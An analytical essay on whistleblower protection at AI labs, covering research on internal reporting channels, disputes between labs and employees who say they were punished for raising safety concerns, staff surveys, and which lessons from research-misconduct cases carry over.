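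Competition between labs gives colleagues as well as managers a reason to resent a report, since most of them own equity. That reason is weak when the delay is short, because each person loses little. In the earlier example, a three-day pause cost a lab $15 million. If its 5,000 employees owned a tenth of the company, they would lose about $300 each on average. They could lose far more if a delay of several months let a rival take the lab's customers, so an engineer who asks for a long delay needs the most protection.

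Warnings about future harm are unusual in science, where allegations mostly concern things that have already happened. A warning can be safer to give because it needn't accuse anybody, but the person who gives it may never be proved right. If the lab fixes the problem, the harm doesn't occur, and colleagues may conclude that it never would have. If an engineer gives five separate warnings, each worth checking but with only a 2 per cent chance of being correct, there is about a 90 per cent chance that all five will prove wrong. A lab that judged the engineer by how often their warnings came true would punish them for raising concerns it needed to check.

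### Whether a better channel changes the outcome

The largest study of internal channels, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), analysed nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Its data came from NAVEX, which sells internal reporting systems. Companies that received more reports later had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid less for both. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Stubben and Welch's summary of an earlier draft, links a one standard deviation increase in a company's use of its system to 6.9 per cent fewer lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4 per cent less in settlements.

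These figures don't prove that reports prevent lawsuits. Companies that used their systems more were also older and more profitable, and a well-run company might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. But if more reports only meant that a company had more problems, we would expect more lawsuits, and Stubben and Welch found fewer. At the very least, a lab shouldn't treat a low number of reports as good news or reward managers for it.

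Stubben and Welch also measured outcomes for companies, not for the people who reported. Of the reports, 55 per cent concerned human resources matters such as harassment, and 8 per cent concerned workplace safety. A company that handles human resources complaints well may still respond badly to a report that its main product is dangerous.

In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required listed US companies to set up confidential, anonymous channels for concerns about accounting, and it strengthened whistleblowers' protection against dismissal. Dyck and colleagues found that, among frauds exposed by outsiders or staff, the share exposed by employees then fell from 18 to 13 per cent. They took this as a sign that the protection had not encouraged employees to come forward.

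The law may have failed, but the fall in employees' share isn't enough to show that it did. Auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 per cent over the same period, partly because other rules had changed. Shares have to add up to 100, so if the auditors' gain had reduced everyone else's share in proportion, employees' share would have fallen to about 14.6 per cent even if they had exposed just as many frauds. A working channel would also let companies fix some problems before they became public frauds, which would keep those cases out of the data.

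The best evidence that rules change behaviour comes from three appeals court decisions that raised the likely rewards under the False Claims Act in some parts of the country and not others. Dey and colleagues found that courts covered by the decisions received 6.9 per cent more whistleblower lawsuits. The Justice Department spent longer investigating them, and a slightly larger share ended in settlement, so the extra suits don't seem to have been mostly frivolous. Larger rewards did not make people less likely to report internally first. Because judges decided where rewards rose, the study comes close to an experiment. But it covers financial rewards for reporting to an outside channel, and it measures whether people reported rather than what happened to them afterwards.

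*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses a different method but reaches a similar view. It examines 30 cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and concludes that an AI whistleblower programme would work better with rewards, protection and anonymous reporting. But all 30 people had blown the whistle, so their cases can't show what would have persuaded those who stayed silent.

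An internal reporting channel may be worse than none if reports don't lead to proper sanctions. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) tested such channels in a laboratory experiment where punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, as it usually is in practice. Laboratory participants have much less at stake than employees, but the title's warning is plausible, because when someone takes a risk to report misconduct and nothing happens, they and their colleagues learn not to report.

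Some channels fail for simpler reasons. Dey and colleagues cite work by Eugene Soltes, who examined 250 companies and found that 20 per cent had obstacles to reporting, such as a wrong or incomplete telephone number or a website that didn't work. A lab can rule out these faults in a few minutes by sending itself a test report.

There is fairly good evidence that changing the rules changes how many people report, and weaker evidence that active internal channels help companies fix problems. There is almost no evidence that a better channel protects the whistleblower's career. Labs that promise protection rely mostly on the reasoning that someone who keeps their pay, project and manager has less to lose.

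### Lab employees who say they were punished

Disputes at AI labs illustrate the differences from science, though in most of them the two sides disagree about why the person left.

Timnit Gebru, who co-led a team on AI ethics at Google, left in December 2020 after the company asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She set out conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation, but Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and did not meet the company's standard for publication. A university rarely has the power to block such a paper.

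Another Google case is closer to research misconduct. Satrajit Chatterjee disputed a paper by colleagues on using AI to design computer chips, lost his job in 2022 and sued. Google said it had fired him for cause, and it stood by the paper. According to AIWI, the company tried to have the case thrown out and then settled it. The settlement meant there was no public finding on whether Google fired him for his criticism.

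Leopold Aschenbrenner says he told OpenAI's board that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, and that he received a formal warning for doing so. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says the leak in question was a brainstorming document about safety that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal.

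Daniel Kokotajlo is often mentioned alongside Aschenbrenner, but OpenAI did not dismiss him. He resigned in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its models became more powerful. His dispute was about the exit agreement, which OpenAI later promised not to enforce. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out that the agreement would have stopped former staff from criticising OpenAI, even based on public facts.

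The most detailed recent allegations concern xAI. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a lawsuit that Devin Kim, a former engineer, filed in June 2026. Kim says that Elon Musk, xAI's founder, expected proper safety testing, but that co-founder Jimmy Ba rejected it. He says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on safety. xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

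A warning about the future fits awkwardly into ordinary employment law. In his complaint, Kim argues that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", including helping to spread weapons of mass destruction. A scientist who reported fabricated data would only have to point to the data. Shortly before Kim sued, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, named him as its president, which shows that the job market can limit the harm to someone who reports, at least for a senior engineer.

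The three researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. An outside investigator could test OpenAI's explanation by checking how it treated employees who shared similar material but had never raised a concern. If OpenAI had only warned them, its explanation would be hard to believe. If it had fired them too, the case for retaliation would be much weaker.

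These cases can't show how often labs retaliate, because they are not a random sample. Suppose 200 lab employees raise serious concerns in a year and their employers retaliate against ten of them. If half of those ten go public, but only one in 100 of the others does, there will be about seven public cases, and five of them will involve retaliation. Someone who saw only the public cases might think that labs retaliate against most people who raise concerns, when the true figure is one in 20. Private settlements and agreements not to criticise a former employer have the opposite effect, because they keep some of the worst cases out of the news.

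### What lab staff say about their channels

Surveys of staff could correct this picture, but few exist. The interviews and anonymous survey behind AIWI's campaign can't show how many insiders distrust their company's channels, but they give some idea of why. One survey respondent expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". That is one person's guess, but it resembles what many scientists reported, such as ostracism and delays.

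AIWI has also designed a survey with Coventry University for staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. It covers the concerns staff could raise, what stops staff from raising them, how their company evaluates concerns, and which reporting channels exist. AIWI plans to publish a report but does not intend to rank the companies.

Respondents to AIWI's survey can skip any question, including where they work. This should encourage frank answers, but it will make each lab's response rate hard to calculate. People with a grievance may also be more likely to answer a survey from a group that supports whistleblowers. AIWI tries to keep out impostors by recruiting through controlled routes and asking questions that only insiders should be able to answer.

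AIWI needs to clarify its survey's privacy promises. It advertises "no metadata collection" on the survey's page, but says further down that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, to catch false responses. The two statements may be compatible if they refer to different kinds of data. An employee deciding whether to trust the survey would want to know what AIWI collects, just as they would want to know what their own company's hotline records.

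### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from science | At an AI lab |
|---|---|
| Secure the records before warning the accused | Applies unchanged |
| Stop people with a stake in the result from overruling the findings | Applies unchanged |
| Help whistleblowers with losses that nobody intended | Applies, but the losses are more often equity, visas and access to models than degrees and authorship |
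| Let an adviser explain the options in confidence | Applies, if the adviser may hear confidential technical details |
| Give investigators several months | Suits misconduct cases, but a decision about a release has to come within days |
| Ask whether somebody broke a rule | Needs a second route for dangers that break none |
| Rely on outsiders to catch errors in published work | Does not apply to unreleased models |
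| Expect about a quarter of whistleblowers to suffer serious harm | Does not apply as a forecast |

The more a measure would cost, the more evidence a lab needs before adopting it. Securing logs and checking that the hotline works cost almost nothing, so a lab should do both without waiting for a study of AI companies. Guaranteeing a year of equity to anyone who reports a concern could cost millions and attract false reports, so a lab has more reason to try it on a small scale first.

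Labs could also produce the comparisons that science lacks. The court decisions were informative because they changed the rules in some places before others. A lab with several offices could introduce a new channel in half of them, chosen at random, and in the rest six months later. It would have too few reports to detect a change in retaliation, but it could ask staff in both groups whether they know how to report a concern and would trust the channel. If the new channel raised the share who said yes from 30 to 50 per cent, about 90 answers from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference, though the lab would need somewhat more if people in the same office tend to answer alike.
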